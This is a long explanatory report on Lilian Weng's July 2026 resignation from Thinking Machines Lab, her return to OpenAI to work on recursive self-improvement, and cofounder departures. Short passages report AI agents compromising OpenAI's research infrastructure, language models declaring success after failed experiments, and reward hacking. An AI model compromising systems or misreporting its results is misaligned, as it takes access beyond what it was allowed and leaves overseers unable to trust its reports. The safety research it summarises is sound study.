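# Lilian Weng's Departure from Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026

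## Who Lilian Weng is and how Thinking Machines Lab began

Lilian Weng is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2024, leaving as vice president of research and safety. She then became one of six cofounders of Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco AI company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Weng resigned in late July 2026. She said being a cofounder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). OpenAI confirmed within about two days that she was rejoining.

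Weng's explanation for leaving was about the job of a startup cofounder, and she did not say she was tired of AI research. Judging that explanation requires knowing something about her earlier jobs and what a cofounder has to do.

### From network science to OpenAI

Weng studied other subjects before moving into AI. She was born in Shaanxi province in China and entered Peking University in 2005 to study information management, according to *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. She earned her doctorate in complex systems and networks at Indiana University Bloomington. Most of the papers that Weng (2015) listed at the end of a slide talk deal with how information spreads online. One is about predicting which memes will go viral from the way a social network divides into communities.

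According to The Org's directory entry *Lilian Weng*, she interned at Facebook, worked at Dropbox as a data scientist and software engineer, and then built machine-learning systems at the lending company Affirm before joining OpenAI in February 2018.

Weng spent her first two and a half years at OpenAI on Dactyl, a project to get a single human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In a 2022 interview with her employer, *The power of continuous learning*, she explained that the team used no real-world training data. It trained the control software in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. The team also varied the simulated conditions at random, a method called domain randomization, because software that works on thousands of slightly different simulated hands has a fair chance of working on the real one.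 She remembered the work as "tremendously exciting, challenging, and emotional".

At the beginning of 2021 she moved from robots to language models and started leading OpenAI's Applied AI Research team. In a farewell post that the Indonesian news site VOI later reported, Weng credited the team with the first versions of three services for outside developers. One turned text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare for similarity, another flagged harmful content, and the third let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular use. Thinking Machines Lab's first product, Tinker, would also be a fine-tuning service.

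The team's other work was an early form of what AI companies now call safety. Weng told OpenAI in an interview that her group had built tests of how readily a language model produces hateful, sexual or violent text, along with a classifier that detects such text and gives the reason it is unacceptable. She also worked on social bias in DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which drew only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. In the same interview, she named safety and alignment, by which she meant getting a model to do what people want, as the most urgent challenges in the field.

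Her responsibilities grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. She formed the Safety Systems team. *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the team's work as covering model behavior, safety evaluation, content moderation and red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weak points. By the time she left OpenAI, the team had more than 80 people and had done the safety work for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the company's voice feature and the reasoning model o1.

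In May 2024, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the lab's safeguards. Weng and John Schulman, who would also become a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, were among its technical experts. In July, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of its preparedness team, which guards against major risks from the most advanced models, and Weng took over that team as well. *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, Rafieyan's profile for Business Insider, described the change as part of a wider effort to consolidate safety research under her. OpenAI promoted her to vice president in August.

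Many people in the field know Weng best for her blog, Lil'Log. She started it in 2017, before she joined OpenAI, when she had read so many deep learning papers that she could no longer keep them in order. She still considered herself a "newbie" and wrote the posts as study notes, believing that the best test of learning something is whether one can teach it correctly. The posts are long technical surveys that often take half an hour or more to read, and 爱范儿 reports that some university courses use them as reference material. The front page, *Welcome to Lil'Log*, lists posts on subjects from video generation to attacks on language models. A 2023 post broke AI agents down into planning, memory and tool use.

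### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Weng announced her first departure from OpenAI in November 2024, three months after the promotion, and gave November 15 as her last day. She wrote on X that she was leaving because, after almost seven years, she felt ready to start again and do something new. VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI* also reports that she expressed pride in the Safety Systems team, expected it to keep growing, and wished everyone at OpenAI well.

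In her farewell post, Weng named no dispute over safety. Six months earlier, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, had resigned in public protest and blamed the lab's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. A polite farewell is weak evidence of what someone thinks in private, but Huxiu concludes that public information gives no basis for treating Weng's exit as a break over safety or as disappointment with OpenAI.

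Less than two weeks after her last day, she published a long post on reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its reward signal to score well without doing the intended task. She was still interested in safety problems, whatever she meant by "something new".

### The founding of Thinking Machines Lab

By then several of her future partners had left OpenAI. Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, went to its rival Anthropic in August 2024. According to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, Murati announced her resignation in September. Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left the same month. In October Reuters reported that Murati was in talks to raise more than $100 million for a new venture.

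Sources disagree about when the venture became a company. Contrary Research dates the founding to February 2025, while The Org lists Weng as a cofounder from January 2025. 爱范儿 counts 20 months back from her resignation, which would put the start in late November 2024, within days of her leaving OpenAI. The dates may mark different events, such as the first work together and the public announcement. The announcement is firmly dated to February 18, 2025, when SiliconANGLE published its launch report, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025).

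In its launch post, the company argued that knowledge of how to train advanced AI was concentrated in a few large labs. Fortune (2025) quotes its complaint that this limited both public debate and people's ability to use AI well. The company promised systems that users could understand and adapt to their needs, and committed to publishing research and code. It also wanted to build AI that works alongside people rather than "focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems", as quoted in Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). The systems were to be multimodal, handling images and sound as well as text.

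eWeek reported that Murati set the company up as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter names some good it means to do for the public, and whose directors must weigh that good against the financial interests of shareholders. It is not a charity. It can raise venture capital, pay out profits and make its founders rich like any other company, and the directors have wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

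Press reports on the company's 2025 fundraising said that Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If so, she can decide any board matter on her own, even if a cofounder disagrees.

The company had six cofounders. The titles below follow Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, a page from a venture capital firm that invested in the company.

| Cofounder | Title at the company | Background |
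|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Chief technology officer of OpenAI until September 2024 |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Cofounder of OpenAI, then about five months at Anthropic |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | Vice president of research at OpenAI until September 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | Cofounder | Vice president of research and safety at OpenAI until November 2024 |
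| Andrew Tulloch | Cofounder | AI researcher |
| Luke Metz | Cofounder | Research scientist at OpenAI |

News reports also refer to a "founding team" of 42, which is Business Insider's count of the company's early staff. It consists of the six cofounders and 36 early employees without that title. The company announced a smaller team at its launch, when Fortune counted 29 employees, at least seven of them from OpenAI. Business Insider must have included people who joined a little later or whom the company left off its first list. The distinction between cofounders and early staff affects how serious the later departures look, because four people are two-thirds of the cofounders but less than a tenth of the 42.

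### What a cofounder answers for

No public document sets out what Weng did at the company. Huxiu found no published list of the cofounders' duties, so outsiders can't tell which product or model team she led, if any. Lightspeed gives only her title, "Co-founder". The Org's page shows her with no team and no direct reports, but it also lists the whole company as having ten employees or fewer, so it is unreliable. In a May 2025 post on her personal blog, Lil'Log, about why models do better when they have more time to "think", Weng thanks Schulman for feedback and direct edits, but the post does not establish what she worked on at the company.

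Company law places duties on directors and officers, and a cofounder may be one, both or neither, so the title alone does little to define a person's legal duties. In practice, cofounders are responsible for whatever the company needs to survive. Huxiu lists team building, recruitment, fundraising, strategy, culture and the expectations of outsiders, in addition to research and products, and argues that a cofounder can rarely separate these responsibilities.

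Recruiting for an AI lab is demanding because so few people can do the work. The leading companies all hire from the same small pool of researchers, as Axios points out, and a researcher who has just joined will soon hear from competitors. People move quickly, and Schulman worked for three labs in well under a year. A cofounder has to persuade people to join and then keep persuading them to stay, often despite offers from much richer companies.

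Fundraising takes up the founders' time for a related reason. Training large models requires enormous computing power, which a new lab has to pay for before it has much to sell, so investors are betting largely on the people. When Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025, five months after its launch and before it had released a product, its founders' reputations were a large part of what it could offer in return. A founder with such a reputation cannot easily step out of view, because investors and recruits may take even a short absence as a sign of trouble.

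Founders also set strategy, deciding what to build, when to release it and how to divide scarce computing power among teams. OpenAI has to make the same choices, but it is big enough to survive a failed project. At a company of 30 people, one bad training run or a product that nobody buys can use up a good part of its money and time, and the founders have to explain the decision to staff and investors.

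Before cofounding Thinking Machines Lab, Weng had led a safety team of more than 80 people through several major releases. That team was nearly three times the size of the company's announced staff at launch. But Safety Systems had a defined task inside an organization where other executives raised the money and set the overall direction, and people above and below her could take over some of her work if she was away. A new company offers a cofounder little of that support. In the 2022 interview with OpenAI, Weng said she was very willing to take on what colleagues considered "dirty" work, so long as it was the biggest thing holding a project back. A startup has plenty of such work, and a cofounder has no job description that assigns parts of it to someone else.

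## What Weng wrote when she resigned

Weng, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, wrote in a message to her colleagues that she wanted her next job to be "scoped" and "more predictable". She then shared the message on X. In the accompanying post, she called leaving "a hard and sad decision", thanked the people at "Thinky", a nickname for the company, and repeated the last sentence of her message: "The future worth building is human." The post drew about 2.1 million views.

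Weng's message was about her health and her work. According to 爱范儿, she did not mention the company's valuation, its fundraising or the staff it had lost. Huxiu goes through the message point by point and reports what kind of job she wanted next, but does not name an employer.

### When she announced it

Weng posted her announcement on X at 19:00 UTC on July 27, 2026, which was noon on Monday in San Francisco and 3 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing. Some outlets date it to Monday, July 27, and others to Tuesday, July 28. The time given here comes from the identification number of the post, which Huxiu links to. X encodes the time of posting in that number.

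Weng wrote on Monday, July 27, San Francisco time, that the next day would be her last. Huxiu gives her last day as Tuesday, July 28. But 爱范儿 published its report on Tuesday in Beijing and kept the word "tomorrow", so its readers would have taken her last day to be Wednesday, July 29. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* wrongly dates her announcement to Tuesday.

| Event | In San Francisco | In Beijing |
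|---|---|---|
| Weng posts her message on X | Monday, July 27, noon | Tuesday, July 28, 3 a.m. |
| 爱范儿 publishes its report | Monday, July 27, 9:10 p.m. | Tuesday, July 28, 12:10 p.m. |
| Weng's last day at the company | Tuesday, July 28 | Mostly Wednesday, July 29 |
| OpenAI confirms that she is rejoining | Wednesday, July 29 | Wednesday, July 29, or Thursday, July 30 |

The same dates explain why headlines give different gaps between her exit and the news from OpenAI. The two days in The Next Web's headline fit a count from the announcement, and the 24 hours in Huxiu's fit a count from her last day.

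爱范儿 reports that Weng spent 20 months at the company, which she described as feeling like a lifetime, but the same article dates the founding to February 2025, 17 months before she resigned. The 20-month figure most likely came from Weng, who was counting from when she began working on the venture. If she started soon after leaving OpenAI, her count includes about three months of work before the company was announced.

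### Seven months of illness

Weng wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other point in her life. She did not name a diagnosis.

*Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) and Huxiu both report that Weng had been ill more often and more severely than ever before. The Next Web and 爱范儿 mention only how often. Either way, Weng was comparing herself with her own past. Outsiders don't know how healthy she was before, so they can't tell from the comparison how serious the illness was.

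Seven months before late July is the end of December 2025. Zoph and Metz, two of the other cofounders, left for OpenAI in January 2026, and 爱范儿 reports that talks over a new funding round fell through the same month. The cofounders' departures may well have left Weng with more work, but she did not make that connection herself, and the timing could be a coincidence.

During those months, the company was also pushing to release Inkling, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported the release on July 15, twelve days before Weng's post. In her message, Weng praised Inkling as a milestone for the company. She had been ill for part of the push and had tried to rest and take ordinary sick leave, but she felt guilty about stopping while everyone else kept working. According to 爱范儿, she said it was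 unpleasant to have to fight off the guilt while resting.

The pressure she described came from watching her colleagues work while she could not. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at the company refused her leave or pressed her to come back early. If her own feelings were the source of the pressure, a longer leave might not have helped much, since she would have felt the same way throughout.

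Weng did not explain why she left just after the company's first model came out. 爱范儿 found it surprising that a cofounder would leave then, but it is less surprising given Huxiu's report that she had been thinking about it for months. She may have waited to avoid disrupting the release, or the end of a big project may have been a natural time to go.

Her main explanation was that the "consistent stress and workload" had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". The Next Web quotes these phrases from Business Insider. Huxiu also reports that she felt unable to keep up the pace a startup demands.

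### The smaller role she turned down

Before resigning, Weng considered staying on in a smaller role with less stress and uncertainty, but decided it would not suit her. By Huxiu's account, she attributed this to her temperament, saying that if she can't give all her energy to her responsibilities, she feels she has not done the job well.

This seems inconsistent with her wish for a "scoped" job, because a smaller role at the company sounds like one. The difference may be that a cofounder who cuts back still knows about everything she is no longer doing, and her colleagues and investors still think of her as a founder. In a job that was narrow from the start, she could give her full effort without leaving anything undone. Weng did not say this, but it fits what she wrote about sick leave. She had felt guilty for weeks or months about stepping back while others carried on, and in a reduced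 role she could have felt that way indefinitely.

Her reason for refusing the smaller role also raises a doubt about any other job she might take. Someone who has to put all her energy into her work can overwork in a narrower job too, because having fewer responsibilities would not change how she approaches them.

She wrote that she still loved AI and still enjoyed reading new research. Her recent writing supports this. On July 4, eleven days before Inkling came out, she published a technical blog post about how AI systems might improve their own ability to do research.

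Weng did like some parts of being a cofounder. In another post on X, which an aggregator reproduces without a date, she wrote that the "fun part" was how the job "forced" her to think in new ways about company strategy and team building. She also wrote there that working on problems that are "not well defined" often gives her "simple joy". That is compatible with wanting a well-defined job. Weng wanted to limit her responsibilities, and a researcher can spend years on an open question while someone else handles hiring, money and the next product launch.

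### The apologies and the last line

Weng's message uses the words "sorry" and "letting you down" several times, and 爱范儿 concludes that she worried most about failing her colleagues. That seems a fair reading, since some of the people reading it may have joined the company partly because of her.

The sentence she ended on, "The future worth building is human", is harder to interpret. It could express support for the company, which had promised at its launch to build AI that works alongside people. It could also be about people's limits, including her own. Huxiu reads it the second way and remarks that the line applied first to Weng herself. Its Chinese translation means roughly "putting people first", which is more of a moral principle than her English wording. Weng repeated the sentence in public but did not explain it.

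### How colleagues replied

Murati replied to the post, "We'll miss you," adding, "I'm glad that you're putting your health first." According to 爱范儿, she also called building the company together a precious experience, and Huxiu reports that she thanked Weng for everything she had done there.

Soumith Chintala also sent good wishes. He is best known as a core developer of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build and train neural networks, and had become the company's chief technology officer in January 2026, after Zoph left. 爱范儿 reports that Saurabh Garg also wrote to her, and that in most of the messages, people told her that her health mattered more and she should get some rest.

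Murati must have replied quickly, because 爱范儿 included her reply in a report published about nine hours after Weng's post. It was still Monday evening in San Francisco, two days before OpenAI confirmed that it was hiring Weng. Nothing Murati wrote shows whether she knew by then where Weng was going.

Public replies to a colleague leaving because of her health are nearly always kind, so these are weak evidence, though still some evidence, of how people at the company felt. When Zoph left in January, the company and OpenAI publicly gave conflicting accounts of his exit, which shows that Murati does not always keep such disagreements private. Huxiu saw no sign of one in Murati's reply to Weng.

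### What the headlines added

Weng gave stress and workload as her reason for leaving. Several outlets made the story more dramatic, mostly by changing a word or two.

Ramesh reports that Weng stepped down because of "severe health issues", and later refers to her "deteriorating health" and "agonizing guilt". "Severe" has some basis, since Weng wrote that the past seven months had been the worst of her life for illness. But she was comparing those months with her own past, not saying how ill she was, and she gave the workload as her reason for leaving. "Deteriorating" goes further because it implies that she was getting steadily worse, which doesn't follow from her being ill often over seven months.

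Ramesh also credits Weng with realizing that human stamina cannot scale the way software models do. 爱范儿 had made the same comparison two days earlier, but as its own comment on the news. The comparison may well reflect Weng's view, but there is no good evidence that she wrote it.

A subtler change is that some reports present her job as the cause of her poor health. The Next Web writes that "the job was making her ill", and Axios that being a cofounder was taking a toll on her health. Her phrase "beyond what my health can sustain" could mean that, but she may also have fallen ill for reasons unrelated to work and then found a cofounder's workload more than she could manage. Huxiu's paraphrase, that the stress and workload were more than her body could bear, allows for both readings too.

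The difference matters to anyone citing her case as evidence about working conditions in AI. If the job made her ill, her case is an example of a startup damaging someone's health. If she was ill for other reasons, it shows that a startup is a hard place to work while ill, which is a much weaker criticism. The first reading is more natural because she complained of "consistent" stress and wanted a different kind of job rather than time to recover, but only Weng could confirm it.

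Weng told her colleagues that she wanted to go on working in AI, so The Next Web's headline, that she "left the AI race", is wrong. The Next Web reports what she told them a few paragraphs below the headline. The headline makes her return to OpenAI look like a change of heart between Monday and Wednesday.

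## Her return to OpenAI and whether it fits the reasons she gave

On Wednesday, July 29, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. OpenAI confirmed the hire to TechCrunch and Business Insider. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 also reported the confirmation in *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026), published at 6:11 a.m. on Thursday, Beijing time, which was 3:11 p.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco. OpenAI therefore confirmed the hire within 51 hours of Weng posting her resignation.

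OpenAI gave few details. Huxiu reported that Weng would lead a senior team serving the company's internal research and support work across its research groups, including recursive self-improvement. 中财网 wrote "especially" instead of "including", which makes recursive self-improvement her main job rather than one of several. Both accounts paraphrase an English statement in Chinese, so the difference may come from the translation. Neither gives her title or the size of her team.

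Her last job at OpenAI was in safety, while this one focuses on speeding up research. The two can overlap, but OpenAI's statement, as these outlets report it, mentions no safety duties.

### What recursive self-improvement looks like

In recursive self-improvement, each improved version of an AI system carries out the next round of improvement. *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a small working example in which AI agents rewrote their own harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model that controls how the model plans, which tools it can use, what it keeps in memory and how it checks its results.

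An agent first attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench-2.0, a test in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. It then reviewed the records of its failures, grouped the failures by cause and proposed small changes to its harness. A change was kept only if the agent did no worse on either the tasks it had studied or a separate set. The agent then repeated the process with the new harness, so each round of edits was made by an agent that the previous round had improved.

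Hu tried this with three models, without retraining them. The pass rate on the second set of tasks rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% for Qwen3.5 and from 42.9% to 57.1% for GLM-5. These figures probably overstate the gains slightly, because the procedure also used the second set to decide which changes to keep.

OpenAI wants to automate much more than this. On September 6, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

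Before June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a human researcher. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Weng's team presumably works on making these agents more productive, but OpenAI has not described the team's projects.

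### The essay of July 4

Weng was writing about this subject before she resigned. On July 4, 23 days before her announcement, she published a survey of research on agents that improve their own harnesses. It was her second long post in two weeks, according to Sina's *深度｜翁荔连更2篇博客* (2026). The first was about scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much better a model gets with more data and computing power.

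Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, expects harnesses to improve first and thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely to start with a model directly rewriting its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. Better harnesses would let agents do more AI research, which would produce smarter models. She thinks a good harness still needs a good model. In one 2023 experiment she discusses, a program repeatedly rewrote the code it used to improve other programs. Results got better from round to round with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

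Much of the essay is about what can go wrong, including reward hacking, which Weng had covered in her November 2024 post. She argues that the tests and permission controls should probably sit outside the part the system can edit. She also describes an attempt by Trehan and Chopra to have language models turn research ideas into finished papers. Human experts picked four ideas, and only one became a paper. One recurring fault was that the models declared success after failed experiments.

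She writes near the end, "Humans should move up the stack, not be removed from the loop," meaning that people should supervise at a higher level as agents take over the detailed work. She adds that the technology is there for humanity's future and not the other way around. That is close to the last line of her resignation message, so the line sounds less like a comment on her own health and more like something she already believed about AI.

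Some readers took the essay as a clue to what Thinking Machines Lab was working on. Latent Space's *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026), an issue of an AI newsletter, guessed that it hinted at the company's thinking. Huxiu cautions that posts on Weng's personal blog should not be equated with internal research. That caution seems right, since the essay reviews published papers and reports no experiments from the company.

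The essay is better evidence of what interested Weng. Latent Space remarked that her posts had become rare since she became a cofounder. She had published four in 2024, and now she published two in two weeks, while she was already thinking about leaving. Her attention may have been returning to research, or she may have finished two drafts at about the same time. Either way, OpenAI hired her to work on a subject she had just chosen to study closely.

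### Why the move looks inconsistent

Two days after Weng resigned over stress and workload, OpenAI confirmed that she would lead a senior team. The Next Web wrote that the new job was "not obviously" calmer, and that she had wanted a slower pace but got "the fastest problem in the field".

OpenAI's later disclosures about that summer strengthen the objection. On July 20, nine days before it confirmed the hire, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Researchers had to reorganize their work under tighter restrictions. On August 7, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to more restrictions. If Weng started soon after the announcement, she joined during this disruption and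 about a month before the deadline for the research intern, conditions that are hard to call "more predictable".

The timing raises a doubt about her motives too. Companies seldom create a senior post and fill it in two days, so Weng had probably been talking to OpenAI before July 27. She could have had other reasons to go. Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. OpenAI has far more computing power than a young startup. A skeptic could accept that Weng was as ill as she said and still suspect that she had other reasons for leaving and left them out.

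Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (August 17, 2026) opens with Weng but makes a different complaint, that AI founders often seem to leave once they have had enough, whereas earlier founders had a reputation for "eating glass" before they would abandon their mission, employees and investors. This complaint is about commitment, so it could apply to Weng even if health was her only reason for leaving. But it is unfair to her in particular, because being ill is not the same as being unwilling to put up with hardship.

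### Why it may not be

Weng said she wanted a "scoped" and "more predictable" job in AI. According to Huxiu, she also did not want to be a cofounder again. She did not say she planned a long rest, so returning to OpenAI within days does not contradict what she wrote.

The new job meets one of her conditions, since she is not a cofounder. Huxiu reports that TechCrunch also thought the choice looked contradictory but noted that a defined research job at an established company may bring less direct startup pressure. Ramesh likewise describes Weng as trading that pressure for OpenAI's "structured environment".

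Her history also supports the move. If her last seven months at Thinking Machines Lab were the worst of her life for illness, she was ill less often at OpenAI, so she had some reason to think she could manage there again. She also knew many of the people and how the place worked. But OpenAI has changed a great deal since she left in 2024 and may be harder to work at now.

It is less clear that her responsibilities will be well defined. Huxiu calls the new job a relatively clear research task, but the role it says OpenAI confirmed sounds broader. A team that supports work across research groups can receive requests from all of them, and its leader has to decide which to turn down. Weng might find that difficult, given her reason for rejecting a smaller role at Thinking Machines Lab.

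The accusation that she contradicted herself is therefore weak, though it is reasonable to doubt whether the new job will be easier on her. Huxiu defends her explanation but accepts that nobody can say the OpenAI job is lighter, because her hours, the scope of her management and any health arrangements are not public.

### The facts that would help

The two readings lead to different expectations about four things that neither Weng nor OpenAI has disclosed.

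| Missing fact | If being a cofounder was the problem | If OpenAI's offer was the main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| When talks with OpenAI began | After she became ill and started thinking about leaving | Possibly before she became ill |
| Time off before starting | Probably some | Probably little or none |
| Her hours | Shorter or steadier than at the startup | As long as before, or longer |
| Her team and duties | A limited team with one defined area | A large team with duties that keep growing |

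The date of the first talks would be the best evidence of her motives, but only if they began very early. People who spend months deciding whether to leave a job often look for another before resigning, so talks in May or June would fit either explanation. Talks before late December 2025, when the seven months of illness began, would be much harder to reconcile with her account.

Whether Weng took time off between the two jobs is weaker evidence. She may have felt well enough to start at once without the pressure of running a company, or OpenAI may have wanted her quickly. A month's rest would suggest that both sides took her health seriously, but people who change jobs for more money or computing power also take breaks first.

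Her hours and team size would mostly show whether the job suits her. Even if she turned out to be working 70 hours a week and managing 100 people, she could have been sincere in July. She could have asked for a limited job and been wrong about what she was getting, or accepted more work later. How long she stays may eventually be more informative, although people also leave good jobs for unrelated reasons.

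### Since August

As of early December 2026, Weng, OpenAI and her colleagues do not appear to have said anything publicly since August about her start date, her hours or her health. Axios wrote on August 17 that she had "rejoined" OpenAI but gave no start date. Silence about an employee's health is normal and does not indicate whether things are going well or badly.

OpenAI's September 6 account of its progress toward recursive self-improvement does not mention Weng, although this is the area she came back to work on. OpenAI published it 39 days after confirming her return, and many of its figures stop in July or mid-August. Even if she started immediately, she could have contributed little to the results it describes.

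## Andrew Tulloch's move to Meta and the financial reasons founders leave

Weng was the fourth cofounder to leave Thinking Machines Lab. The first was Andrew Tulloch, who went to Meta in October 2025. Weng said she left because of stress and workload, but most of the coverage of Tulloch's move was about pay, because Meta had reportedly offered him more than a billion dollars earlier that year. If money explains most of the cofounders' exits, then either Weng is an exception or her account is incomplete.

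### Meta's approach to the company and to Tulloch

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was hiring researchers for a new "superintelligence" group. According to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, Meta first tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, and Murati refused. Within weeks, Zuckerberg had approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

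His main target was Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. According to his personal website, Tulloch helped train OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg offered him a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, given top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Tulloch turned it down. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* cites a Wired report that nobody else at Thinking Machines had accepted an offer from Meta at that point.

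Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". According to the Australian website Boss Hunting, he added that the value of any pay package depends on the stock rising. The Independent reports that he also denied that Meta had ever been interested in buying Thinking Machines.

Stone's reply is consistent with a very large offer. In the remarks these outlets quote, he neither denied that Meta had made Tulloch an offer nor gave a figure. To use invented numbers, if Meta had offered shares worth $500 million at the time and their price tripled over six years, they would be worth $1.5 billion. A reporter could fairly give that as the maximum value, and Meta could still fairly object that it had not offered $1.5 billion. The two accounts of the takeover are harder to reconcile, although one chief executive may see an informal conversation as a bid when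 the other does not.

### Why Tulloch left is not known

Tulloch told colleagues on Friday, October 10, 2025, that he was leaving, and the company confirmed it the next day. A spokeswoman said he had decided to "pursue a different path for personal reasons" (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta*).

Companies use "personal reasons" for anything from a family illness to a better offer. The phrase also came from a spokeswoman, not Tulloch, so it is much weaker evidence of his motives than Weng's message is of hers.

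Tulloch's pay at Meta doesn't help explain his move, because nobody has disclosed it. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* notes that the $1.5 billion figure refers to the offer he refused. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that he had gained attention as one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, a reputation that probably comes from that refused offer.

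Tulloch turned down an enormous sum from Meta in the summer but agreed to go in October, which doesn't show that money changed his mind. Meta may have improved its terms, but he may also have wanted to return to a place he knew, or thought less of the startup's prospects after a few more months there.

### The others who went to Meta

By mid-May 2026, 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left. Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) counted seven who went to Meta, five who went to OpenAI and one who went to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That accounts for all 13, so Tulloch must be one of the seven. Half of the six cofounders had left, compared with 10 of the other 36 early employees, or 28%. Six people are too few to prove much, but being a cofounder had clearly not made anyone more likely to stay.

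One of the seven was Joshua Gross, a software engineer who helped build Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. He wrote on LinkedIn that he "had a blast" working on it. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak, also members of the founding team, joined Meta too.

Luke Metz, another cofounder, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and then moved to Meta's Superintelligence Labs in August, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. With his move, at least eight members of the founding team have gone to Meta. Thinking Machines Lab was hiring from Meta over the same period, and TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* describes a "talent grab that runs in both directions".

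Some of the offers to the founding team reached hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. One person who left told Business Insider, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down." Recruiters also pursued less senior staff. Sam Agre, a cofounder of the recruiting firm People In AI, said he had sent them messages with subject lines mentioning "$1.5 million" in cash pay. Thinking Machines' careers page listed salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers.

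### How vesting holds people and then lets them go

A startup can't match those salaries, so it pays partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees earn this equity over time, which is called vesting, and usually earn none of it until a first date called the cliff. Anyone who leaves keeps what has vested and gives up the rest.

Four people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that one-year vesting cliffs were a factor in the departures, along with the size of rivals' offers. Many early employees reached their cliffs in the first months of 2026, and their equity vested monthly after that. The company declined to comment and has not published its vesting terms, so the schedule below is an illustration that assumes a one-year cliff and equal monthly vesting over four years, which is common at startups.

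| Leaves after | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Nothing | 100% |
| 12 months | 12/48, or 25% | 75% |
| 20 months | 20/48, or about 42% | About 58% |
| 48 months | 100% | Nothing |

On these terms, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the twelfth month, and about 2% more vests at the end of the thirteenth. People thinking about leaving therefore have a strong reason to wait for the cliff and a much weaker one to stay after it.

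The cliff does not explain Tulloch's exit. He left eight or nine months after the company began, before any of his equity would have vested under this schedule, which would have given him a reason to stay. He may have had better terms, since founders sometimes negotiate credit for time they have already worked, or Meta may have compensated him for the equity he lost.

A four-year vesting schedule with a one-year cliff doesn't explain Weng's timing either. She left after about 20 months, well past the cliff, and such a schedule has no milestone at that point. She would have kept about 42% of her shares and given up the rest.

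At the $12 billion valuation from the company's July 2025 funding round, a founder's grant of 1% would be worth $120 million on paper. After 20 months, the founder would have earned $50 million of it. The other $70 million would vest over the next 28 months at $30 million a year, which a rival would have to beat. An offer of $200 million over four years pays $50 million a year, and from Meta much of that would be cash or publicly traded shares.

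The comparison reverses if the startup's value rises. Late in 2025, Thinking Machines Lab was reportedly discussing a new round at $50 billion. At that price, the same founder's unvested stock would bring in about $125 million a year, before dilution from the new round. A founder who believes in the higher valuation is better off staying. 爱范儿 reported that the funding talks fell through in January 2026, which may have made staying a harder choice for everyone with unvested shares.

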